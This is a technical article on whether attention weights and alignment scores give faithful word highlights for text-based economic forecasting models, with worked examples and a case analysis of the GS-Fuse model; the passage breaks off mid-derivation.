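# Attention and Alignment Highlights as Explanations of Text-Based Economic Forecasting Models

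## What a text-fusion forecaster is and how its word highlights are made

A text-fusion forecasting model is a machine-learning model that combines a text with a numerical series to predict the series' future values. In economics, the text is often an official announcement, such as a central bank's interest-rate statement or a monthly inflation release, and the series is a stock index, a bond yield or an exchange rate. Forecasters add the text because past prices cannot contain what an announcement is about to disclose. *CAMEF* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that monetary policy decisions and employment reports often move markets by changing what investors expect about growth and risk.

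Developers of these models often publish the forecast with a highlight, a copy of the announcement in which some words are shaded as important. The shading usually comes from one of two numbers that the model computes while making the forecast, an attention weight or an alignment score. How the model computes and uses that number determines whether the highlight shows what the forecast depends on, though readers easily assume that it does.

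### From announcement to forecast

*DualCast* (2026), a forecaster for financial prices, uses past prices and a stream of news, filings or posts to predict the price path over a fixed number of future steps. No text may be dated after the forecast is made, because otherwise a news story about a market fall could help to "predict" the fall.

Suppose a central bank publishes the headline "Committee raises rates", and a model has to predict a stock index over the next two hours from the headline and the last two hours of prices. The model first splits the headline into three tokens, which can be words or pieces of words. A text encoder, usually a language model that someone else has already trained, then turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Language models build these vectors in context, so each token's vector also holds information from neighbouring words.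 For example, the vector for "rates" after "raises" differs from the vector for "rates" after "cuts".

A second encoder does the same for the prices. In *Dual-Forecaster* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this encoder rescales the series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, cuts it into short stretches called patches, and turns each patch into a vector. Fusion then mixes the word vectors with the price vectors. A decoder, which may be as small as a single layer, converts the mixture into the forecast. Some models output a list of future prices, while *Dual-Forecaster* outputs the parameters of a probability distribution over them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to bring its forecasts closer to the outcomes that followed.

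### Ways to fuse text and prices

Concatenation joins the text's numbers to the series' numbers and passes the combined list to the rest of the model. Pei, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Temporal Fusion for Financial Market Forecasting*, use it to predict whether stocks in London's FTSE 100 index will rise or fall the next day. Their system first reduces the text to a few numbers. Decision trees turn news into a classification signal, and a language model turns each financial report into five ratings. These numbers are joined to the price history and the macroeconomic series, and the attention in the later layers runs over time steps, so the system has no word-level weights to show as highlights. Other concatenating models keep the words separate for longer. The survey *Towards Cross-Modality Modeling for Time Series Analytics* (2025) describes one, Time-LLM, which places the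 vectors of a text prompt in front of the vectors of the series.

Cross-attention uses one kind of data to weight the elements of another. *Context-Aware Probabilistic Modeling with LLM for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CAPTime, a model in which each patch of the series has its own learned query. The model compares this query, a vector, with each token of the text to give the token a weight. The weighted average of the tokens summarizes the text for that patch. The model adds this summary to the patch's own vector and passes the sum to a language model whose parameters stay fixed.

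Gating puts a learned valve between the text and the forecast. One fusion module in *Time-IMM* (2025), a benchmark for irregularly sampled series, first makes a forecast $Y$ from the numbers alone, then computes a correction $\Delta Y$ with the help of the text, and mixes the two versions with a gate $G$ between 0 and 1:

$$Y^{\text{fused}} = G\,Y + (1-G)(Y+\Delta Y) = Y + (1-G)\,\Delta Y$$

If the numerical forecast is 100 and the text-informed correction is −2, a gate of 0.1 gives 98.2 and a gate of 0.9 gives 99.8. A higher gate reduces the text's effect in this module, but increases it in others. Because a model can weigh words first and apply the gate afterwards, the same highlighting can accompany a forecast that depends heavily on the text and one that barely depends on it.

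These three designs are the most common, but there are others. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) trains nine forecasting models with ten ways of injecting text, including plain addition and a version that keeps only the part of the text signal that is not already in the series. The choice of design can affect accuracy. *When Does Context Routing Help?* (2026) built four mechanisms into the same forecaster. On transport data, the real text improved accuracy by 9.5 percent when the model merged text and numbers only at the output, by 3.6 percent with gating and by 2.9 percent with cross-attention.

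### Attention weights

The standard formula for attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In the usual cross-attention forecaster, the queries $Q$ come from the price data, while the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the tokens. The model multiplies each query by each key, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a raw score for how well the two match. It divides this score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query or key vector, so that scores don't grow merely because the vectors have more entries. The softmax function then raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one.

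Take one price patch and the three tokens of the headline, and let the scaled scores be 2 for "raises", 1 for "rates" and 0 for "Committee". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. What the patch receives from the text is

$$0.67\,v_{\text{raises}} + 0.24\,v_{\text{rates}} + 0.09\,v_{\text{Committee}}$$

where each $v$ is the value vector of a token. The weight says how much of each vector enters this one average. It is silent on what the vector contains and on what later layers do with the result.

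The weights in the formula always sum to one, so a text with nothing useful in it still receives the full weight, and some word always ranks highest. *When Does Context Routing Help?* attributes a weakness of cross-attention to this kind of indifference to whether the text is useful. On energy data, where a statistical test had found no significant link between text and series, adding the text through cross-attention made forecasts 5.9 percent worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. There is also rarely a single set of weights. The original transformer ran eight attention calculations ("heads") side by side in each layer, and its decoder had six layers that weighed the input text, which makes 48 sets of weights for every position in the output. Anyone building a display with one shade per word has to choose among such sets or average them.

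Vaswani and colleagues mentioned, as a side benefit, that attention might make models easier to interpret. By 2019, researchers were disputing whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

### Alignment scores

Fusion combines text and time series so that the model can predict from both. *Multi-modal Time Series Analysis* (2025), a tutorial and survey, treats alignment as a separate kind of interaction. Alignment determines which piece of text belongs with which piece of the series, and it needs its own score.

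That score is usually a cosine similarity. For a token vector $u$ and the vector $w$ of a time step,

$$\cos(u,w) = \frac{u\cdot w}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With two-number vectors, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Unlike attention weights, cosine similarities need not sum to anything. Every token in a text may score high, or none.

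Before training, these similarities mean nothing, because the outputs of the text encoder and the price encoder aren't yet comparable. Contrastive training makes them comparable. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) made the method widely known with CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The training algorithm takes a batch of $N$ real pairs, scores all $N \times N$ possible pairings, and adjusts the encoders to raise the similarity of the $N$ real pairs and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ wrong ones. For example, four announcements and their four price series form sixteen pairings, four right and twelve wrong. Each CLIP batch held 32,768 pairs, which form more than a billion pairings. This training teaches a model to match texts with price series, and a model can become very good at that without predicting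 anything.

Dual-Forecaster applies the method to time series. Its training objective adds a forecasting loss to a contrastive loss, which compares one summary vector for a whole text with one for a whole series. Other methods work with individual tokens. *Multimodal Language Models for Financial Forecasting from Interleaved Sequences* (Koval, Andrews and Yan, 2025) gives "salient" tokens more weight when aligning news with stock prices. *GS-Fuse* (Zhang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) matches single tokens of US announcements to single steps of a price series.

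Contrastive training can clearly help a forecaster. On artificial data, Wu and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.631 for Dual-Forecaster when its text described the past series. When they removed the contrastive loss, the error rose to 0.687, which is worse than the 0.652 they measured with no text at all. They also present a grid of similarities between texts and series, in which the true pairs stand out, and interpret it as a sign of multimodal understanding that improves the forecasts. The error figures support the value of the training but are much weaker evidence for this interpretation of the grid. A high similarity between a text and a series shows that the encoders have learned to match them, but the forecast may not use the features that produced the match.

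### From a score to a coloured word

Turning either number into a highlight requires a choice at each step. Someone has to reduce the scores to one per token, by picking a head and a layer, or by averaging or taking the largest value over the time steps. If a word was split into pieces, their scores have to be combined. The software then maps the scores to shades or marks only the top few.

The mapping from weights to shades can greatly change the reader's impression. If the software makes the highest weight fully dark and scales the others in proportion, the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become shades of 100, 37 and 14 percent. But in a statement of 500 tokens with almost equal weights of about 0.002, a token with the highest weight, 0.004, would also appear fully dark.

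CAPTime is a typical example. Yao and colleagues took the attention weights between the last patch of an energy series and segments of an accompanying report, and shaded segments with higher weights darker. They conclude from the shading that the model identifies a link between falling energy demand and lower gasoline prices. A version of the model without text missed the turn and forecast the wrong path. This is decent evidence that the text as a whole helped in that case, and wider tests also suggest that text helps. On health data, removing the module that extracts information from the text raised the mean squared error from 1.154 to 1.326. But none of these results isolates the effect of the dark segments. The useful information could have come from a pale segment, or from several segments together, and the two forecasts would have been the same.

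### Faithful, plausible, and three different questions

The shaded passage in the energy report looks right, since falling demand does tend to lower prices. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the plausibility of an explanation should be kept separate from its faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. On this account, a heat-map over a text is a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision, and that claim needs testing.

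Human approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to the model's workings, because people who could tell that by looking would not need the explanation. Better user performance cannot establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so faithfulness is a matter of degree, and a method may be faithful enough for one task or kind of input and useless for another.

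Faithful to what, though? A reader who sees a shaded announcement may take it to answer any of three questions:

1. Which words does the model give weight to?
2. Which words would change the forecast if they were missing?
3. Which words moved the market?

An attention highlight shows, almost by definition, how much weight the model gave each word, as long as readers are told which weights are displayed. However, Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that an attention weight describes only one point in the calculation, and that the vectors it applies to may already contain information from other words.

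The question about missing words concerns the forecast itself. The simplest way to answer it is to take the forecast made from the full text and subtract the forecast made from the text without word $i$. Bastings and Filippova found that researchers who use attention as an explanation often don't state their purpose, but usually want to answer this question by finding the input words most relevant to the prediction. They also note that the output's sensitivity to a word (how far it would move if the word changed) can differ from the word's saliency (how much it actually contributed to this particular prediction).

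Inspecting a model cannot establish what moved the market, because that depends on what investors expected beforehand. An inflation rate of 3.2 percent is a shock if analysts had forecast 3.0 percent but not if they had forecast 3.2 percent, and the release may not mention their forecast. The model may also be wrong about the market, in which case a perfectly faithful highlight would show which words led to the error.

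All three answers can differ for a single announcement. In the text "Committee raises rates by a quarter point; inflation remains elevated", "raises" might have the darkest shade. Deleting it might barely move the forecast, because "by a quarter point" still indicates the change. Investors might have expected the increase for weeks and sold shares because of "elevated". The highlight would then be accurate about the weights, but misleading about the forecast and irrelevant to the market's reaction. Most of what follows concerns the second question, whether the forecast depends on the highlighted words, because that is what people usually want a highlight to show and experiments on a model can test it.

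## What the mathematics of attention allows one to infer

The attention formula rules out some interpretations of a highlight, because a word's attention weight is only one of the quantities that determine its effect on the output. Finding out how far a particular forecast would move without its most darkly highlighted word requires an experiment.

### Weight times value

In the headline "Committee raises rates", the price patch gave a weight of 0.67 to "raises", 0.24 to "rates" and 0.09 to "Committee". Real value vectors have dozens of entries, but suppose that each has only one: 0.1 for "raises", 2 for "rates" and 0 for "Committee". The attention output is then

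$$0.67\times 0.1+0.24\times 2+0.09\times 0=0.067+0.48+0=0.547$$

Each input adds its weight times its value vector to the output, so a large weight on a small vector adds little. "Rates" supplies 88 percent of this output with 24 percent of the weight, while "raises", the darkest word in the highlight, supplies 12 percent.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed correcting attention weights by multiplying each one by the vector it applies to, after all the head's own transformations, and measuring the length (norm) of the result. They tested this on 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT, a 2018 language model. BERT gave large weights to full stops, commas and the markers that separate passages, but these tokens generally contributed little by this measure. For the separator marker, the weight and the length of the vector before weighting had a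 rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT's vectors were also shorter for common words, while its weights hardly varied with word frequency.

The norm of a contribution is a better measure than the attention weight, but it ignores direction. For example, the contributions (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have norm 3, but they sum to zero.

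Nor is a contribution the same as the effect of deleting a word. If "raises" disappears and the other vectors stay as they are, softmax shares its weight among the remaining words, and the output rises from 0.55 to 1.45. The word added almost nothing itself, but it was keeping weight away from "rates". In general, if $o$ is the output and token $t$ has weight $\alpha_t$ and value $v_t$, deleting the token changes the output by

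$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(o-v_t)$$

The effect of deleting a token depends on how far its value lies from the average. If the value of "raises" were 1.45, it would have both the largest weight and the largest contribution, but deleting it would not change the output, because the other two words also average 1.45.

### What later layers do to a weight

The attention output still has to pass through the rest of the model. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a text classifier small enough for them to write out its explanations as formulas. It has one attention layer followed by one linear layer, $W_\ell$. With a single head, its output is

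$$f=\sum_t \alpha_t\,W_\ell v_t$$

If $W_\ell v_t$ is zero, the final layer removes the token's contribution, whatever its attention weight. If $W_\ell v_t$ is negative, the token lowers the output. Attention weights are never negative, so highlights based on them cannot distinguish words that raised a forecast from those that lowered it.

Lopardo and colleagues compared the weights with two post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training by probing how its output responds to its input. The gradient measures the response to a tiny change in a token's input vector. For this classifier it equals

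$$\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\,(v_t-\tilde v)\,W_k^{\top}q\right]$$

where $\tilde v$ is the attention-weighted average of the values, $q$ is the query, $d$ is the number of entries in it, and $W_v$ and $W_k$ turn the token's input vector into its value and key. The first term comes from the change in the token's value and the second from the change in its weight. Since $\alpha_t$ multiplies both, gradients and attention weights often agree to some extent. But the bracket can be close to zero, or negative, for a token with a large weight.

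The other method, LIME, replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the outputs. For long texts, its score for a word approaches 1.5 times the difference between the word's contribution and the placeholder's. Both methods therefore take the final layer into account, which is the main reason Lopardo and colleagues consider them more informative than the weights. The researchers' proofs cover one layer, without the skip connections and extra non-linear steps of a full transformer, and they warn that the results may not carry over directly. But a deeper model transforms the attention output more times, so there is little reason to expect its raw weights to be more informative.

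### Each position carries other words

A highlight assigns a vector's whole weight to the word at its position, even though the vector also carries information from other words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to measure how strongly the vector at each position in BERT responds to each input word. After the first layer, the word at the vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6 percent of the total response. After the last of the twelve layers, it accounted for 10.7 percent, and at 30 percent of positions some other word had a larger share.

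However, a simple trained mapping recovered the original word from the last layer's vectors 93 percent of the time. So a shaded "rates" does refer to "rates", but some of the information the model took from that position may have come from "raises" or from a word in the next clause. Many text-fusion forecasters apply cross-attention to the output of a finished language model, where this mixing has already happened. Later experiments show that attention weights are a better guide when the encoder handles each word without its context.

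Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights back to the input words. Their first method, attention rollout, assumes that half of each new vector comes from the old vector at the same position, through the skip connection, and half from attention:

$$A=0.5\,W_{\text{att}}+0.5\,I$$

Here $W_{\text{att}}$ is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying these tables across layers gives each input word a share of the final vector.

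Suppose an encoder layer receives only "raises" and "rates", and both positions give 0.8 of their attention to "raises" and 0.2 to "rates". Under the half-and-half rule, the vector at "raises" is 0.9 "raises" and 0.1 "rates", and the vector at "rates" is 0.4 "raises" and 0.6 "rates". A price patch then gives a weight of 0.2 to the "raises" position and 0.8 to the "rates" position. The share of "raises" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. Highlighting the raw weights would show "rates" as four times as important as "raises", while rollout makes the two words equal.

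Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input word to the output position. Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and compared the effects with each method's scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This large improvement didn't carry over to a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with gradients instead and the correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, respectively.

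Rollout corrects only for mixing between positions. It leaves out the value vectors and everything that happens after attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a theoretical study of transformers that predict a single number, therefore uses "influence" only for the rollout calculation, not for what happens to the model's actual vectors. Rollout also ignores which output is being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. If a forecasting model computes all its future steps from one summary vector, rollout will give the same map for the first minute as for the second hour. Rollout gives poor results with text-generating models. *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to such a model and measured an average precision of 23.1 on question-answering data, against 73.7 for its own method, which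 suppresses the attention to chosen tokens and measures the effect on the output.

### Different weights, same output

The weights 0.07 for "raises", 0.27 for "rates" and 0.66 for "Committee" give an output of 0.007 + 0.54 + 0 = 0.547, the same as before. "Committee" is now the darkest word, but the forecast is unchanged because the rest of the model receives the same number.

Brunner and colleagues proved that, in general, different attention weights can produce the same output when the text is long enough. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens and the value vectors have $d$ entries. A change to the weights leaves the output unchanged if its effects cancel out in each of the $d$ entries, and the weights still sum to one if the changes sum to zero. These are $d+1$ linear conditions on $n$ numbers, so infinitely many changes satisfy them when $n>d+1$. Softmax weights are always positive, and they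 stay positive if the change is small enough. In statistical terms, the weights are not identifiable from the output. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries per head, so the result applies to any text of more than 65 tokens. For a central bank statement of 500 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 435 independent directions without changing the output.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that a head can't produce arbitrary weights, because it has to compute them from queries and keys. With keys of 64 entries, the table of raw scores can have at most 64 independent rows. For a sample of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights per review, and every set required more than 64 independent rows. They concluded that attention weights are more identifiable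 than Brunner and colleagues had thought, though still not unique. The objection has less force for forecasting models. If the queries come from twelve price patches and the keys from the words of a long text, the table has only twelve rows, so the limit of 64 doesn't rule out any weights.

A trained model still computes only one set of weights for a given text and price history, and the proof does not show that it could easily have computed another. The proof does rule out an inference from the weights alone, because two very different highlights can be followed by exactly the same calculation.

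Brunner and colleagues' remedy, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In the headline example it leaves 0.01 for "raises", 0.27 for "rates" and 0 for "Committee", which matches the contributions much better than the raw weights do. These numbers no longer sum to one, and in other cases some are negative, which makes them awkward to show as shading. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) offers a variant, "efficient attention", whose weights do sum to one. The paper argues that they are always a proper probability distribution, but they can also be negative. With the same three values and raw weights of 0.005, 0.99 and 0.005, the variant gives "Committee" −0.02. The paper's experiments are more persuasive than this part of its proof. When Naim and Asher replaced one set of efficient weights with another, the predictions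 shifted, as they should if the part with no effect has been removed.

### Attention sinks

Language models often give a large share of their attention to an "attention sink", a token with little or no meaning, such as a marker at the start of the text or a full stop. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes receives 20 to 50 percent of all attention. The token's meaning explains little of this, since *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens.

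The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, and weight placed on a token with a small value vector barely changes the output. Kobayashi and colleagues' finding about BERT's separator marker fits this explanation well. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports it with theorems about a task in which the model must respond only when a trigger token appears. A one-layer softmax model that solves the task must form a sink at every position without the trigger, and a deeper one must do so in at least one place. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the task without any sink.

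*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token becomes a sink because, in models that read from left to right, every later position can draw on it, while it can draw on none of them. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Weight on a sink is not available to the other words, just as weight on "raises" was not available to "rates" in the deletion example. Researchers have not settled whether sinks do anything more. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work on models that process images and text, in which the sink carries information about the whole input and affects what the model writes.

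Hiding the sink can make a highlight more misleading. Suppose a start marker receives an attention weight of 0.90, "raises" 0.06, "rates" 0.03 and "Committee" 0.01. If a developer drops the marker and rescales the rest, the three words get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes a nearly inactive head look strongly focused on "raises". The evidence on sinks comes mainly from attention within language models. A forecaster's cross-attention weights must also sum to one, so they could form sinks, but this would need checking in each model.

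### When attention gives fair credit

Some mathematical results are more favourable to attention. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the players one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average amount it adds to the payoff. When "raises" and "by a quarter point" each suffice to indicate the increase, deleting them one at a time gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each half the credit, because each comes first in half the orders.

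Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values for any payoff if some tokens receive more attention than others. The same is true of attention rollout. They argued that attention flows are Shapley values, provided that the players all come from the same layer, such as the input words, and the payoff is the total flow through the network.

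Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, found a gap in the proof that attention flows are Shapley values. The proof assumes that tokens in the same layer cannot affect each other's flow. But if two tokens can each send up to 0.5 to a third, which can pass on only 0.5, either token alone adds 0.5 to the total, and adding the other then contributes nothing. The Shapley value of each is 0.25, whereas a flow algorithm may give 0.5 to one and 0 to the other. They repaired the result by computing each token's flow separately and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value by construction, and they call the correspondence trivial.

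Even the repaired version divides up only attention, because its payoff does not include the value vectors, the later layers or the forecast. A word can therefore receive a fair share of the flow and still have no effect on the predicted price.

### Limits on every attribution method

SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide up the forecast itself among the inputs. SHAP uses Shapley values, while Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these methods can also fail badly. Its main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs (the baseline). It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input,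 each input's score depends only on its own function.

If a model's only input is the inflation rate, completeness requires that input's score to equal today's forecast minus the average forecast over the baseline. A score of 2 is possible whether the forecast is flat or rising steeply around today's inflation rate, because forecasts at inflation rates far from today's can shift the average to give 2 in either case. A user therefore can't infer from the score whether slightly higher inflation would change the forecast.

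The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, provided that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as classes of neural networks usually do. For any test based on such scores, the lowest rate of correct detections across the class is no higher than the highest rate of false alarms, so the test's worst-case guarantee is no better than that of random guessing. Real training might avoid these worst cases. But when Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing at finding which inputs the output was sensitive to, and in which direction. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but not on images.

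*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for single features fail even on some very simple functions when a group of features is correlated, and it proposes scoring groups instead. Correlation is a particular problem for forecasters because each price resembles the one before. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tested eight methods on three small forecasting formulas, and none was right on all three. In the hardest case, the second price was always a fixed multiple of the first, and the formula contained a term that cancelled out whenever this held. All eight methods gave the first price a non-zero score, which the paper counts as an error because the term never affects a forecast on real data. That verdict is debatable, since the formula does use the first price and its forecast would change if someone altered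 that price alone. Whether the score is wrong depends on whether the user is asking about realistic inputs or any possible input.

Attention weights are neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not cover them. But it does imply that replacing an attention highlight with a SHAP highlight does not guarantee a better answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. Gradients are reliable for tiny changes to an input, but an announcement changes by whole words. The direct approach is therefore to edit the words, run the forecaster again and compare the forecasts.

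## GS-Fuse: tracing whether the highlighted score reaches the forecast

For some models, we can tell from the equations, without editing any text, that the highlighted score cannot affect the forecast because it never enters the calculation. GS-Fuse appears to be such a model. Zhang and colleagues built it to forecast three US stock indices and two Treasury yields after official announcements, and they illustrate it with two highlighted texts. Their equations are detailed enough to trace a word through almost the whole model. However, the paper gives no formula for the step that pools many vectors into one, and the released code may differ from the paper elsewhere, so the conclusions below apply to GS-Fuse as described in the paper.

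### From the announcement to the forecast

GS-Fuse takes as input the text of an announcement and the five-minute prices leading up to its release. The price window is as long as the forecast, which is 35, 70 or 140 steps (half a trading day, one day or two days). A ready-made language model turns the text into one vector per token, and a ready-made time-series model, MOMENT or Kronos, turns the prices into one vector per step. Zhang and colleagues keep both models fixed and train a small projection head on top of each that converts every vector to 1,024 entries. $H^E$ denotes the projected tokens of the event text, and $H^X$ denotes the projected price steps.

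Cross-attention (CA) then runs in both directions. Each token weighs the price steps, and each price step weighs the tokens. Pooling reduces the two sets of results to one vector each, $t$ for the event and $s$ for the price series:

$$t=\text{Pool}\big(\text{CA}(Q{=}H^E,\;K{=}V{=}H^X)\big),\qquad s=\text{Pool}\big(\text{CA}(Q{=}H^X,\;K{=}V{=}H^E)\big)$$

A fusion gate $\alpha$ mixes the two vectors entry by entry, and a small decoder turns the mixture into the forecast:

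$$z=\alpha\odot t+(1-\alpha)\odot s,\qquad \hat Y=\text{Decoder}(z)$$

If the first entries of $t$ and $s$ are 2 and 4, and the gate's first entry is 0.25, the mixture's first entry is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5.

That is the whole forward path. The scores for individual words belong to a side branch, which starts from the same $H^E$ and $H^X$. It passes both through two more projections and computes the cosine similarity between every token and every price step, divided by 0.2 (equation 18 in the paper). It also gives each token a salience score (equation 21):

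$$a_j=\text{softmax}_j(w\cdot h_j)$$

Here $h_j$ is the token's vector and $w$ is a learned vector. The salience scores are positive and sum to one over the text, so as highlights on a page they would look exactly like attention weights. The branch picks the 256 tokens with the highest salience, which Zhang and colleagues call anchors, and measures how badly each one matches the prices. Its only output is a training loss, the sum of these mismatches weighted by salience.

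| Part of GS-Fuse | Used in training | Used in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Projection heads | yes | yes |
| Cross-attention and pooling | yes | yes |
| Fusion gate and decoder | yes | yes |
| Token-to-step similarity | yes | no |
| Salience score | yes | no |

Deleting the side branch from the trained model, or replacing its salience scores with random numbers, would leave every forecast unchanged. A highlight built from these scores therefore can't show which words the forecast depends on. Zhang and colleagues attribute their highlights to the token-alignment module without saying which of its two scores they displayed, but in the model as published, neither score is used to compute the forecast.

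The undefined pooling step makes this conclusion uncertain. If pooling takes a plain average, it holds. But a designer could reasonably weight the average by the salience scores, and then salience would affect the forecast, although the token-to-step similarities still would not. Anyone running the code could test this quickly by scrambling $w$ and checking whether the forecasts change.

GS-Fuse's forecasts do use word weights, namely the cross-attention weights from each price step to the tokens. Displaying these would have all the limitations of attention weights, but it would at least show numbers used to compute the forecast.

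### How a training-only score can still improve forecasts

None of this makes the side branch useless. Zhang and colleagues train GS-Fuse in three stages: the price side alone, then the text side alone, then everything together. In the last stage the training algorithm minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{forecast}}+0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{gate}}$$

The alignment loss has two parts. One raises the similarity of $t$ and $s$ for the same event, as in ordinary contrastive training, and the other is the token loss from the side branch. The token loss adjusts the vector $w$, the branch's own two projections and the two projection heads. Of these, the forecast uses only the heads, so word matching can improve a forecast only through them.

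That channel seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, retraining the model with parts left out, and the full model had the lowest errors. Removing the token alignment raised the error, and removing both the gate and all alignment raised it the most among the versions that use both text and prices. They conclude that the gate and the alignment complement each other. This result makes sense only if the projection heads keep learning in the last stage, which they imply but do not state. If the heads were frozen, the token loss could not affect the forecast even during training, and the gain from token alignment would have to be noise.

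The ablation removed the token alignment before training, so the projection heads learned something different and the error rose. This is not the same as removing the alignment after training, which would not change the forecast because the heads would keep what they had learned.

Image models have worked this way for years. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) introduced SimCLR, which learns by matching altered copies of the same picture. During training, a small projection head sits on top of the image encoder, and the contrastive loss is applied to the head's output. Users then discard the head and work with the layer below. Features from that layer were more than 10 percent better for classification when the model was trained with a head than without one, and more than 10 percent better than the head's own output. The paper conjectures that matching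 trains the head to discard information, such as colour or orientation, that a later task may need.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have since given this idea a mathematical form in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*. Let $Z_1$ be the features before the head, $Z_2$ the features after it, $R$ the matching target and $Y$ the labels of the later task. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The researchers prove that $I(Y;Z_1)$, how much the features before the head reveal about the later task, is at least $I(Z_1;R) - I(Z_1;Z_2) + I(R;Y)$. They treat $I(R;Y)$ as a constant.

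The guarantee for the later task improves when the features before the head contain more information about the matching target and when the head's output shares less information with its input. On this account, a good head filters out information irrelevant to matching. In tests on standard image datasets, estimates of the guarantee rose and fell with actual accuracy across many head designs.

GS-Fuse's token-to-step similarities come from such a pair of extra projections. If these behave like SimCLR's head, the similarities reflect a filtered version of the text, while the forecast uses the unfiltered one. A word that influences the decoder could then have low similarity to every price step. The SimCLR evidence comes from image classifiers, and nobody seems to have measured what GS-Fuse's projections discard. Still, that evidence shows that a component used only in training can help a model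 considerably and yet be a poor guide to what the model later uses.

### What the salience score learns

The vector $w$ appears only in the token loss, so that loss alone determines which token vectors it favours. For one anchor token, the matching loss is

$$\ell_j=-\log\frac{e^{p_j/0.07}}{e^{p_j/0.07}+\sum_n e^{q_{jn}/0.07}}$$

where $p_j$ is a weighted average of the token's similarities to the price steps of its own event, and $q_{jn}$ is its similarity to the $n$th price step belonging to some other event in the training batch. The average favours the steps that the token already resembles most. Nothing in the formula specifies which step a word ought to match.

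The loss is close to zero when a token resembles its own price window much more than it resembles the others. With batches of 32 announcements and 140 price steps each, there are 31 × 140 = 4,340 wrong steps, so a token that resembles every step equally has a loss of ln 4,341, or about 8.4.

The token loss for the whole announcement is $L=\sum_j a_j\ell_j$, with $\ell_j$ counted as zero for tokens outside the anchor set. To see what training does to salience, write $u_k=w\cdot h_k$ for the score of token $k$ before the softmax. Raising $u_k$ increases that token's salience and takes some from every other token:

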